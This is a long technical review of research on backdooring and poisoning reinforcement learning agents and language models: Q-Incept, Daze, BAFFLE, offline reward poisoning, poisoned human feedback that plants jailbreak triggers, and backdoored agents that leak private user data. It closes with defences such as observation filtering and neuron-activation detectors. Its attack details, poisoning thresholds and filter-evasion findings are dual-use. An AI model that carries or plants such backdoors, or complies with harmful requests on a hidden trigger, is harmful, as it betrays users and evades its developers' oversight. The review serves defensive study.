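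The practical version of Q-Incept avoids such ties by always using the highest or lowest reward seen, but it can't always offset the change fully. If an unrewarded step leads to the start state, raising the next reward from 0 to 1 requires lowering the unrewarded step's reward by 0.9, but that reward is already 0. The step then looks 0.9 better than it should whenever the attacker poisons the next one. This has little effect at low poisoning rates. The researchers report that the practical version succeeded more often than a direct implementation of the theory, with similar returns.

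### How well Q-Incept works with limited rewards

The researchers compared three attacks on agents trained with PPO and required each attack to keep its false rewards within the range of rewards it had seen so far. In CAGE-2, one of the seven environments, the agent must defend a simulated computer network, and the target action was to do nothing. The table gives average success rates over five training runs, at the higher of the two poisoning rates tested in each environment.

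| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The agents poisoned with Q-Incept also played well without the trigger. Their average scores in the four Atari games were within about 7 per cent of those of clean agents that the same group trained for a later paper.

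The researchers then stopped relabelling actions but kept the rest of Q-Incept, including how it chooses steps and rewards. On CAGE-2, the attack's success rate fell from 93.2 per cent to under 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the false actions make the attack work, although they report the test for only one environment.

The poisoning rate Q-Incept needs varies a lot between tasks. On Qbert, it still succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time at a rate of 0.03 per cent, but only 21.1 per cent of the time at 0.01 per cent. On CAGE-2, its success rate fell to 30.6 per cent when the researchers halved the poisoning rate to 0.5 per cent.

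Highway Merge was the hardest task, even with one step in ten poisoned. Rewards there are always positive, so the attacker can't penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger, and a crash ends the episode at once. The training run is also short, which gives the attacker's DQN little time to learn. When the researchers gave the attacker a network they had already trained on the task, average success rose to 93.4 per cent. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the task may therefore do much better than the table shows.

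For the artificial triggers in CAGE-2 and Safety Car, the researchers added an extra value to the agent's observation and set it to 1 when the trigger was present. This makes it easier to compare the attacks fairly, but it doesn't show how an attacker would present a trigger to a real network defender or car.

Q-Incept also worked against DQN agents on Qbert, with success rates of 92.6 per cent at a 0.5 per cent poisoning rate and 88.5 per cent at 1 per cent. Because DQN reuses old records, an edit that helps early in training may not help later. The attacker therefore altered records each time the learner drew them from the buffer, rather than once when they were stored. This requires continuing access to the training process.

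Q-Incept avoids abnormal rewards, but its edited records can still show events that are impossible in the task. In the start-state example, the record shows the agent stopping and the episode continuing. A developer with a clean copy of the simulator could replay some recorded actions and check whether they lead to the recorded states. This check would be harder in a highly random environment, where the same action can lead to many different states.

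The extra network also slows training. On Qbert, the researchers' machine ran 730 steps per second with Q-Incept and 1,038 with SleeperNets. A developer who knows how fast training normally runs might notice the slowdown.

### Daze: an attack without access to rewards

Q-Incept must read rewards to find the outcomes worth relabelling, but the supplier of a malicious simulator often can't read them. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun et al., February 2026) introduces Daze, an attack that doesn't need them. Moving at random is a bad strategy in almost any task, so the attacker can punish the agent by making it move at random, without knowing what the task rewards.

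At a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger instead of carrying out the action, and the agent chooses again. If the agent responds with any other action, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps.

During those steps the agent is "dazed". The simulator marks the states it returns with another pattern, such as noise, so the agent can learn to treat dazed states differently from ordinary ones. The developer's code calculates correct rewards throughout, and they tend to be low while the agent moves at random.

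In the start-state example, an agent that stops at the trigger gets to choose again, so it can still continue and earn 9, though the one-step delay reduces this to 8.1. If the agent tries to continue at the trigger, the simulator picks between the two actions at random. Half the time the agent stops and earns nothing, so its average return is 4.5, which makes stopping the better choice.

During training, the simulator cancels the target action after a trigger, so the agent never experiences what that action really does. A robot in the real world carries out the action.

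In games with a fixed set of actions, the researchers dazed the agent for eight steps whenever it ignored the trigger. For continuous actions, such as motor commands, the number of dazed steps grew with the distance between the agent's action and the target. Being dazed for fewer steps when it came close helped the agent find the target action.

The length of this punishment mattered more than how often the trigger appeared. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Rathbun and colleagues tried settings from one to sixteen dazed steps per unit of distance. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the attack's success rate rose from 40 per cent with one step to 96 per cent with sixteen. With sixteen steps, a poisoning rate of 0.25 per cent was enough for 95 per cent success, while a rate of 2 per cent cut the robot's average ordinary return by about a third.

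### When is Daze guaranteed to work?

The formal guarantee assumes that, in the original task, whenever a policy does no better than random choice in some state, another policy beats random choice in every state and earns a higher return from every state.

Under this assumption, Rathbun and colleagues proved that every optimal policy in the altered task takes the target action in every triggered state. For continuous actions, the attacker accepts any action within a chosen distance of the target, so the agent gains nothing by getting closer. They also proved that an optimal policy in the altered task is optimal in the ordinary states of the original task, because an agent that always takes the target action when triggered is never dazed and so gains nothing by behaving differently elsewhere.

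Strictly speaking, the start-state example breaks the assumption. Once the agent has continued, every action earns 1, so a random choice is as good as any other. Daze still works because a random action at the start can end the episode. The researchers make the same point about an agent choosing between two equally long routes. A random choice does no harm there, but a dazed agent will probably soon reach a state where a random choice is harmful.

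### Daze in simulation

The researchers tested Daze on three continuous control tasks in MuJoCo. The target action set every motor command to −1, which made the robots fall over or stop moving. The attack counted as successful at a given moment if every command was within 0.2 of this target. The table gives averages over five training runs at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent.

| Task | Daze | TrojDRL, adapted | SleeperNets, adapted | Benign return with Daze | Return of a clean agent |
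|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |

The trigger in all three tasks was an artificial flag added to the end of the agent's state, and another value of the flag marked dazed states. A real robot would not normally have an input like this. The results therefore show that an agent can learn the hidden response in a simulator, but not that an attacker could activate it later.

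The poisoning rate also excludes the dazed steps, although the simulator alters them. They made up another 0.3 per cent of training steps on Hopper and 2 per cent on Half Cheetah, bringing the total affected on Half Cheetah to about 3 per cent.

The rival attacks may have done badly partly because of how Rathbun and colleagues adapted them. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for tasks with a fixed set of actions, so the researchers had to invent versions for continuous actions. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used TrojDRL's reward rule on the same three tasks in PyBullet, a different simulator. The attack succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time, although the agents lost more than half of their ordinary performance on Hopper and about a third on Half Cheetah. The tests differ in other ways too, but they suggest that attacks that alter rewards can succeed more often than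 the table shows.

In four Atari games, Daze achieved success rates between 97.6 and 99.9 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent, using a small checkerboard in the image as the trigger. SleeperNets reached 100 per cent in all four. Its success rate on Frogger was 0 per cent in the Q-Incept experiments, which limited its rewards, so that limit apparently did not apply here. Daze is therefore about as effective in these games as an attack with full control over the rewards.

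The researchers also claim that Daze preserved ordinary performance much better than its rivals did, but this is less certain. They say that every attack used a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent, yet the returns they list for Q-Incept are identical to those in their 2025 paper for lower rates. The returns also varied widely between training runs.

Daze also worked with other learning algorithms. With TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, it succeeded at least 99.5 per cent of the time on the MuJoCo tasks. Against DQN, its success rate was about 95 per cent on Qbert. On Breakout, its success rate was 74 per cent at a 0.3 per cent poisoning rate and 90 per cent at a 1 per cent poisoning rate.

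Checking the rewards would not reveal Daze, because they are all genuine. However, the simulator sometimes carries out a different action from the one the agent chose, or none at all, so a developer could look for the attack by comparing the agent's commands with the simulated robot's movements.

Robotics developers often add noise and random disturbances to a simulator so that the trained policy can cope with the real world. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could present the triggers and dazed states as some of these disturbances. They have not tested whether this would fool a developer.

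### Daze on physical robots

The researchers also wanted to know whether the backdoor would still work when an agent trained in a simulator was moved to a real robot. They trained agents for two tasks in PyBullet. In the intersection task described earlier, a Turtlebot2 had to let another robot clear the crossing first. In the other task, a Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table three metres away.

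Both agents took their visual input from a depth camera, and the trigger was a plus-shaped object in front of it. The simulator varied the object's size and position during training so that the agents would recognise it under different conditions. In the laboratory, the researchers cut the shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling.

Daze succeeded 92.3 per cent of the time in the intersection task and 93.2 per cent in the delivery task. These figures come from simulated episodes, although the paper lists them under "Real World Environments". SleeperNets reached 99.8 per cent in the intersection task, but its average benign return was a third lower than a clean agent's.

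The evidence from the physical robots consists of videos and plots of their movements. The Turtlebot waited and crossed safely without the trigger, but when the trigger was present it began to stop, then drove forward and hit the other robot. The Fetch robot normally moved slowly to keep the ball balanced, but with the foam shape in view it turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

For each task, the plots compare one run with the trigger and one without. Rathbun and colleagues give no success rate for the physical robots, so the demonstration shows that the backdoor can transfer from simulation but not how reliably. They also made transfer easier by building each room and its simulated copy to nearly the same size, with flat walls around both.

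### Evidence from other research groups

The same research group developed SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze, so tests by other groups would be valuable. Two papers from other groups rerun earlier attacks, but neither includes Q-Incept or Daze.

UNIDOOR, by Ma and colleagues, still uses false rewards but adjusts their size during training. The attacker first lets the agent learn its ordinary task for a while, then poisons its experience while monitoring both the ordinary return and the trigger's success. If the trigger isn't working well enough, the attacker raises the false reward. Once the trigger works, the attacker lowers the reward if ordinary performance starts to suffer, and gradually narrows the range of rewards until it settles on one value.

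UNIDOOR also writes the target action into some of the poisoned records. This is especially useful for continuous actions, because an agent with countless possible motor commands will rarely try the target action by chance. UNIDOOR makes these changes at a fixed frequency, whereas Q-Incept relabels actions that turned out well.

The researchers tested UNIDOOR on 11 tasks with 53 different backdoors. When an agent had a single backdoor, the attack succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time on average, and the agent kept 93.9 per cent of its ordinary performance. TrojDRL's reward rule averaged 57.6 and 90.8 per cent on the same two measures. When the researchers planted several backdoors in the same agent, UNIDOOR's average success rate fell to 67.7 per cent, and in one task with several agents it was 4.9 per cent.

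This supports the earlier finding that no single fixed reward works everywhere. But UNIDOOR chooses whichever reward makes the attack work, and it doesn't keep that reward within the natural range. In a task where the target action loses the agent a lot of reward, the attacker may have to raise the backdoor reward high enough for a range check to catch it.

*TooBadRL* suggests replacing the reward for the target action with the highest reward seen early in training, a value that would pass a range check. In the start-state example, that reward is 1, so stopping would still yield a lower return than continuing (1 versus 9). The method suits tasks where a single wrong action reduces the return only slightly.

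*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* reports success rates from a physical robot, which the Daze paper does not. It was first listed in January 2026, a month before the Daze paper, so Rathbun and colleagues' claim to have first demonstrated a backdoor on robotic hardware is open to question. The robot in the January paper, a TurtleBot3, had to reach a goal using a camera and a laser distance sensor. The attacker could place a printed patch on the floor but couldn't change the distance readings.

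A fixed patch may fail when the distance readings differ from those in training. The researchers therefore used an image generator to produce many versions of the patch, and inserted them at the training steps with the most influence on the policy. They poisoned 5 per cent of the steps. On the physical robot, the results for agents trained with PPO were:

| Attack | Goal reached without trigger | Target behaviour with trigger |
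|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| The paper's own attack | 89.1% | 83.5% |

With a single fixed patch instead of generated ones, the new attack succeeded only 43.4 per cent of the time. High success in a simulator may therefore be a poor guide to success on a real robot, where the attacker controls only part of what the policy observes. The SleeperNets result should be treated with some caution because the paper describes it as a "representation-level" backdoor, although it works by changing rewards.

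The new attack doesn't use false rewards. Under its threat model, the attacker can alter only a small share of the training images. But the published algorithm also updates the policy directly, so that its speed and steering match the target whenever the patch is in view. This requires control of the learning algorithm, which a malicious contractor would have but someone who supplies only images or a simulator would not.

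## How can recorded data and human feedback be poisoned?

In offline reinforcement learning, a developer trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded experience, and the agent takes no actions until training is over. This suits tasks where trial and error would be slow or dangerous. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) gives the example of medicine, where an agent can't experiment on patients but can learn from plentiful records of how doctors treated them.

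An offline attacker can finish before training begins, whereas an attacker on live training must be present while the agent learns, either in person or through malicious code. The offline attacker only needs to get altered records into a dataset that others trust. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the attacker provides or processes data in a field where anyone can share experience and developers reuse it to save resources.

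Unlike the SleeperNets attacker, an attacker who poisons recorded data can't test the trigger on a half-trained policy and poison more if its effect fades. They also usually don't know which learning algorithm the developer will choose. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to behaviour that the data cover, because an agent that can't try an action can't correct a mistaken estimate of its value. Researchers call this pessimism. An attacker who changes only the rewards can therefore promote bad behaviour only if the dataset already contains some.

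### BAFFLE: a backdoor in a dataset

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can plant backdoors by editing only the dataset, without access to the environment or the training run and without knowing the learning algorithm.

The attacker must first find out which actions would do the most harm. Low rewards in the data are a poor guide, because a competent policy usually collected the data, and even its lowest-reward actions may have been sensible. Gong and colleagues instead trained a second agent on the same records to minimise its return. They then picked records at random, added the trigger to each observation, replaced the action with the one this agent would take, and gave it a high reward.

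A "high" reward here is one that exceeds 75 per cent of the rewards in the dataset, which is well within the natural range. In the robot tasks, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values, so each reading looks ordinary on its own. In the driving task, the trigger is a white four-by-four-pixel square in the corner of the image. Gong and colleagues don't describe changing the next state, so the altered record probably shows the bad action leading to the same state as the original action. This makes the bad action look even better, much as relabelling does in Q-Incept.

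The researchers altered 10 per cent of the records in four public datasets and used nine offline algorithms to train agents on each dataset. In the main test, the trigger appeared once per episode and lasted 20 steps. Robot episodes run for up to 1,000 steps, and driving episodes averaged about 200. The table gives averages over the nine algorithms, on a scale from the deliberately bad agent to the best clean one.

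| Task | Records in the dataset | Return lost without trigger | Return lost with trigger | Change in triggered return after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 9.6% | 63.2% | +3.4% |
| Half-Cheetah | 1 million | 0.3% | 53.9% | +8.1% |
| Walker2D | 1 million | 3.0% | 64.7% | −0.9% |
| Carla-Lane (driving) | 100,000 | 0.7% | 47.4% | +1.2% |

The effect varied widely around these averages. On Hopper, the trigger reduced the return of an agent trained by behavioural cloning by 86 per cent. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards, so the false actions must have caused that loss. In the driving task, an agent trained with implicit Q-learning lost only 9 per cent. Gong and colleagues concluded that none of the nine algorithms is immune. That holds for the averages, although a few of the agents had barely learned their task to begin with.

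In the fine-tuning test, the researchers trained the poisoned agents further on the clean records that the attack had replaced, for a tenth as long as the original training. When they then showed the trigger every 20 steps, the agents did hardly better than before fine-tuning. This is probably because the clean records, like the normal games in the BACKDOORL test, gave the agents little or no practice with the trigger. Longer fine-tuning might have removed more of the backdoor.

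Ten per cent comes to 200,000 records on Hopper and 10,000 in the driving task. A dataset's publisher could easily alter that many, but someone who contributes a few episodes to a large collection could not.

### Changing only the rewards

Xu and colleagues studied an attacker who changes only the rewards and wants the agent to perform badly in general, without a trigger. The attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm and can't observe the training, but needs the complete dataset, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

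The attack exploits a pessimistic algorithm's tendency to settle near the best policy that the data cover, as judged by the recorded rewards. The attacker tries to make a bad policy that the data cover look like the best one. To find this bad policy, the attacker trains an agent on the dataset with every reward reversed, and also trains several agents to find good policies. The attacker then raises the rewards for recorded actions close to the bad policy's choices and lowers them for actions close to the good policies' choices.

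Xu and colleagues limited the total size of the changes and the largest single change, but not the number of records changed. They set the total at the amount needed to reverse the sign of 30 per cent of the rewards. In a dataset of 1,000 rewards of 1, reversing 300 of them to −1 is a total change of 600. Lowering all 1,000 rewards by 0.6 gives the same total. The share of records altered therefore can't be determined from this limit, and the limit can't be compared directly with BAFFLE's 10 per cent.

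The researchers tested the attack on six datasets from D4RL, a standard collection. A D4RL score of about 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. A "medium" dataset contains records from one middling policy, "medium-expert" adds records from an expert, and "medium-replay" contains everything the middling policy did while it was learning.

| Dataset | No attack | 30% of rewards reversed at random | Attack by Xu and colleagues | All rewards reversed |
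|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, medium-expert | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium-replay | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D, medium | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The total score fell by 32 per cent under the new attack and by 15 per cent when the researchers reversed rewards at random. The new attack wasn't always the strongest. Xu and colleagues also adapted two attacks on live training from *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks*. One cut the Half-Cheetah medium-replay score to 1.7, and the other cut the Hopper medium-replay score to 19.2.

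The damage from reversing rewards depends on the behaviour recorded in the dataset. When every reward in the two Walker2D datasets was reversed, the agent trained on medium-replay data scored about zero, because that dataset includes many early failures that the agent could copy. The agent trained on medium data still scored 67.7, because all of its records came from one middling policy and contained little worse behaviour to learn.

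These experiments stop after offline training, so they don't show whether later fine-tuning would repair the policy. Fine-tuning should help more here than it does against a backdoor, because the false rewards concern ordinary situations, and clean records of the same situations would contradict them directly.

### Poisoning fewer records

The fewer records an attack needs to alter, the less data an attacker has to contribute. Two recent attacks choose which records to alter by their temporal-difference error, the gap between an agent's old estimate and the new evidence. Records with larger gaps change the agent's estimates more, so altering them has more effect. The victim's agent doesn't exist yet, so the attacker has to estimate the gaps with their own agent.

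Earlier offline attacks put the same limit on changes to every record. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a formula that concentrates the changes on the most influential records. *CS-GBA* (2026) uses temporal-difference error to pick the records for a backdoor, and reports successful attacks that poison as little as 5 per cent of the data, half the share BAFFLE poisons. It targets conservative offline algorithms, which try to avoid actions unlike those in the dataset.

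Some datasets contain no rewards. Robotics developers often train a policy by behavioural cloning on demonstrations, for example of a person steering a robot arm. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra (2025) planted backdoors in such datasets with small, simple edits. The attacker activates a backdoor by adding a fixed trigger to the policy's input and needs no access to the policy's parameters. The paper claims to be the first to study poisoned demonstrations without rewards. Gong and colleagues had backdoored behavioural cloning agents three years earlier, although their datasets included rewards that the algorithm didn't use.

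### How a dishonest annotator reaches a language model

Developers of language models can't easily write a formula that rewards a good answer, so they often learn one from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. For a single comparison, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

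loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score)) ]

If the reward model gives the better response a score of 2 and the worse one a score of 0, the loss is 0.13 and training changes the scores little. If a dishonest annotator has marked the worse response as better, the same scores give a loss of 2.13, and training pushes them towards the opposite order.

In the next stage, the language model is the policy. It writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. Nobody labels these responses by hand, so an annotator can influence the policy only through the reward model and the prompts.

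Rando and Tramèr examined what one dishonest annotator could do in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). The attacker wants a model that normally refuses harmful requests but complies whenever a secret word appears in the prompt. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. In a share of the comparisons, they added the secret word to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the harmful response was labeled as better. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

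The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller version rated the safer response higher in 73 per cent of test pairs. After Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5 per cent of the data, or 212 comparisons, it did so in only 42.5 per cent of pairs that contained the secret word. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't fall, so a routine test would not have detected the attack.

The policy was harder to corrupt than the reward model, and it acquired the backdoor only when at least 5 per cent of the comparisons, about 2,100, were false. At 4 per cent, the reward model scored the harmful response higher in most triggered pairs, but the policy trained on its scores still behaved safely. This is probably partly because the policy has to write a harmful response by itself before the reward model can reward it. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the method tolerates some false labels because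 honest annotators often disagree.

Once the backdoor took hold under reinforcement learning, the secret word also worked on topics that the poisoned examples had not covered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data, in which the model imitates the chosen responses, did not produce such a general backdoor. An attacker interested in a single topic needed to poison only 3 per cent of the data.

Rando and Tramèr thought poisoning 5 per cent of the data was probably impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts when training the policy. A company that collects ratings automatically from millions of users would find them harder to check than one that employs a small team of annotators.

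Later attacks on preference data have had other aims and targeted other training methods. RankPoison, a 2024 attack, corrupts the comparisons so that a trigger makes the model's answers much longer. PoisonBench, a benchmark from the same year, covers direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites PoisonBench as showing that backdoors are feasible with this method too. Direct preference optimisation removes the stage at which weak poisoning lost its effect in the 2023 experiments, which may make a dishonest annotator's work easier.

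### When a program checks the answers

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares answers with known solutions or runs code against a set of tests. There are then no human preferences to falsify, and an outsider usually can't alter the program.

Even when a program checks the answers, the training problems can still come from outside sources. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, poisoned about 2 per cent of the training data to plant a backdoor that made language models less likely to refuse harmful requests. They did not change the program that checks the answers, so a developer who audits only the reward code would miss such an attack.

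Training with automatic rewards may also fail to remove an existing backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* planted backdoors in language-model agents through supervised fine-tuning on recorded tasks, which is closer to behavioural cloning than to reinforcement learning. When the trigger appeared, the agent sent private user data to the attacker. The paper then trained one poisoned agent further with reinforcement learning, on 200 clean customer-service tasks that gave a reward only for completing the task. Over three rounds, the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35 to 45 per cent, while the attack success rate stayed very close to 99.7 per cent. Here too, the trigger never appeared in the clean tasks.

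The same team also tested the indirect attack described earlier, in which a "teacher" agent follows hidden instructions while collecting examples. The hidden text fooled an agent that had not been trained on the teacher's recordings in 17 per cent of customer-service tasks and 41 per cent of web tasks. For agents fine-tuned on those recordings, the figures were 100 and 92 per cent. In the web experiment, the poisoned examples had to pass two rounds of automatic quality filtering.

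### Does the attacker need a fixed share or a fixed number?

Researchers usually describe poisoning as a share of the data, which implies that a larger dataset offers more protection. If an attack requires poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples for a dataset ten times larger. But if the attack needs only a fixed number of examples, collecting more clean data doesn't make it harder.

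Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations tested this by training language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and each trained on an amount of text suited to its size, from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

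The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of the training text, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens.

The researchers found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed to plant the backdoor. But they studied only a few simple behaviours, and further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later stages that turn a language model into a product.

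The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed on whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Rando and Tramèr trained a policy for two passes over data that was 3 per cent poisoned, so it met more poisoned prompts than a policy trained for one pass at 5 per cent. Yet its backdoor was weaker, and they concluded that the share matters more. But repeating examples isn't equivalent to adding new ones, and the size of the dataset stayed the same. Guo and colleagues claim the opposite, that 200 poisoned examples are enough whatever the size of the dataset. However, the three datasets in their main comparison contain between 8,000 and 13,000 examples, a much narrower range than Souly and colleagues covered.

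*Malice in Agentland* reports sharp thresholds in the number of poisoned examples needed to attack supervised fine-tuning. In the customer-service tasks, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 gave an attack success rate of 1 per cent, but 100 gave 97 per cent. In the web tasks, the attack began to work at 225 examples and reached 99 per cent by 454. The web dataset was about eleven times larger, yet the attacker needed only a few times as many examples. This is more consistent with an attack needing a fixed number of poisoned examples than a fixed share of the dataset, though the tasks and triggers also differed.

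This evidence does not settle the question for policies that control robots, vehicles or networks. Souly and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and their models learned to predict text rather than estimate returns. BAFFLE's main experiments used poisoned shares of 10 to 40 per cent with one dataset per task, so they can't separate the two explanations either.

The amount of false data an attacker needs may depend on the type of attack. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 honest records of an action with a reward of 1, and an attacker adds false records of the same action in the same state with a reward of −1. The average reward falls below zero only if the attacker adds more than 1,000 false records. With 10,000 honest records, the attacker would need more than 10,000. A policy-replacement attack of this kind therefore needs a fixed share of the records for that action and state,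 in this case more than half.

In a backdoor attack, only the attacker's records contain the trigger, so adding clean data doesn't add any triggered examples that contradict them. However, a neural network also applies what it learns from ordinary states to triggered states that look similar, so more clean data could still weaken the backdoor. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by training control policies on datasets of very different sizes, each with the same number of poisoned records.

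## Can a backdoor be found or removed after training?

A developer who receives a trained policy will usually run it many times and check the score, but this does not reveal a backdoor, because the policy behaves normally until the trigger appears. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained one clean agent and one backdoored agent to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both succeeded about 95 per cent of the time. The backdoored agent walked into the lava only when certain lava squares lined up to form a cross.

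Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A black-and-white patch of six by six pixels has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible patterns, and it fits in 6,241 positions on a screen of 84 by 84 pixels. At a million tests per second, checking every pattern in every position on a single frame would take more than 13 years. If the trigger is a series of movements by an opponent, the developer also doesn't know how long the series is.

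Researchers have therefore developed less direct methods. Each requires some combination of the policy's weights (its neural network's parameters), data known to contain no triggers, a simulator, and the means to retrain the policy.

### Filtering what the policy sees

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti et al., 2022) proposes filtering each observation before it reaches the policy. The defender collects clean observations and calculates the main directions in which they vary. These directions define a "clean subspace", and after deployment the filter replaces every observation with the nearest point in it. The defender needs clean data but doesn't have to inspect or retrain the network.

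Suppose a robot has two sensors that measure the same speed, so clean readings always agree, as in (3, 3). The clean subspace is the line on which both numbers are equal, and the filter moves each reading to the nearest point on that line. If a trigger changes the reading to (4, 2), the filter returns (3, 3) and removes the trigger completely. If the trigger changes the reading to (5, 3), the filter returns (4, 4), which removes only part of the change and leaves both numbers 1 too high. If the trigger changes the reading to (4, 4), the filter changes nothing, because that point is already on the line.

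*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same idea to learned controllers in mobile phone networks and adds an alarm. The alarm measures how far the filter had to move the observation:

ρ(s) = ‖s − ŝ‖

Here s is the original observation and ŝ is the filtered one. The system raises an alert when ρ exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, ρ is about 1.4 for the reading (4, 2) and 0 for (4, 4), so the trigger that passes through the filter also raises no alert. The paper's derivation confirms that the filter completely removes a trigger only if all of it lies outside the clean subspace.

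The filter works well against simple triggers. *Plan2Cleanse* reports that a white square cut a backdoored agent's average result in Pong to 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1, and that filtering raised it to 0.97. In Breakout, filtering raised the score from 16.3 to 21.5, compared with 22.9 when no trigger was present.

Vyas and colleagues then tried a trigger that looks like part of the game, a single missing tile in Breakout's wall. The game's rules make this pattern practically impossible, but it resembles ordinary frames closely enough to pass through the filter. The agent's score barely improved at any setting they tried. The calculation also took several days, longer than training the agent.

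A more serious problem is that an attacker may expect the filter. When Rathbun and colleagues tested it against Q-Incept on Qbert, it cut the attack's success rate to 18 per cent for a simple trigger, and the agent still played well. But when the attacker had anticipated the filter, every setting either left the trigger effective or ruined the agent's ordinary play. The 18 per cent figure is therefore optimistic, since the defence is public and a developer should expect a capable attacker to know about it.

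### Recovering the trigger and retraining

The BACKDOORL and BAFFLE experiments suggested that further training on clean data often does little to remove a backdoor whose trigger rarely appears in that data. A developer who could reconstruct the trigger could add it to the training observations and train the policy to behave normally when it appears.

BIRD (Chen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the trigger and fine-tunes the network to remove the neurons that respond to it. SHINE (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs a trigger patch and retrains the policy to ignore it. Both need the policy's weights, and BIRD also needs clean data.

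In tests reported in *Plan2Cleanse*, BIRD raised a triggered agent's result in Pong to 0.96 and its Breakout score to 19.9, but reduced the Breakout score without the trigger by 13 per cent. The paper lists identical scores and standard deviations for BIRD with and without the trigger. This could mean that the trigger no longer had any effect, or that the table repeats one measurement. Neural Cleanse, a similar method designed for image classifiers, did much worse and cut the Breakout score without the trigger from 22.9 to 8.2.

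The evidence for SHINE is mixed. *Plan2Cleanse* reports that its researchers could not reproduce SHINE's published results, even after using the official code and exchanging emails with SHINE's first author. But in the InfrectroRL experiments described earlier, SHINE worked well against TrojDRL in Pong. Its performance may depend heavily on the experimental setup.

### Reading the policy's neurons

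A trigger that blends into the scene may still produce unusual activity inside the network. Vyas and colleagues recorded how strongly neurons in the lava-crossing agent responded during 10,000 clean episodes. They treated responses between each neuron's 2nd and 98th percentiles as normal. Their detector flags an episode if too many neurons fall outside their normal ranges.

The best version of the detector caught 92 per cent of episodes that contained the trigger and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of clean ones. The detector needs the network's weights and clean episodes, but it uses very little computing power and requires no retraining.

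These figures probably overstate what a defender would achieve. The researchers tried nine detectors at 80 threshold levels and reported the best combination, which they could only identify by using episodes with the trigger. A real defender doesn't have those episodes. They also tested only one backdoored agent. The researchers hoped to use such a detector to hand control to a person, but the detector classifies whole episodes. They did not measure whether the alarm comes before the harmful action.

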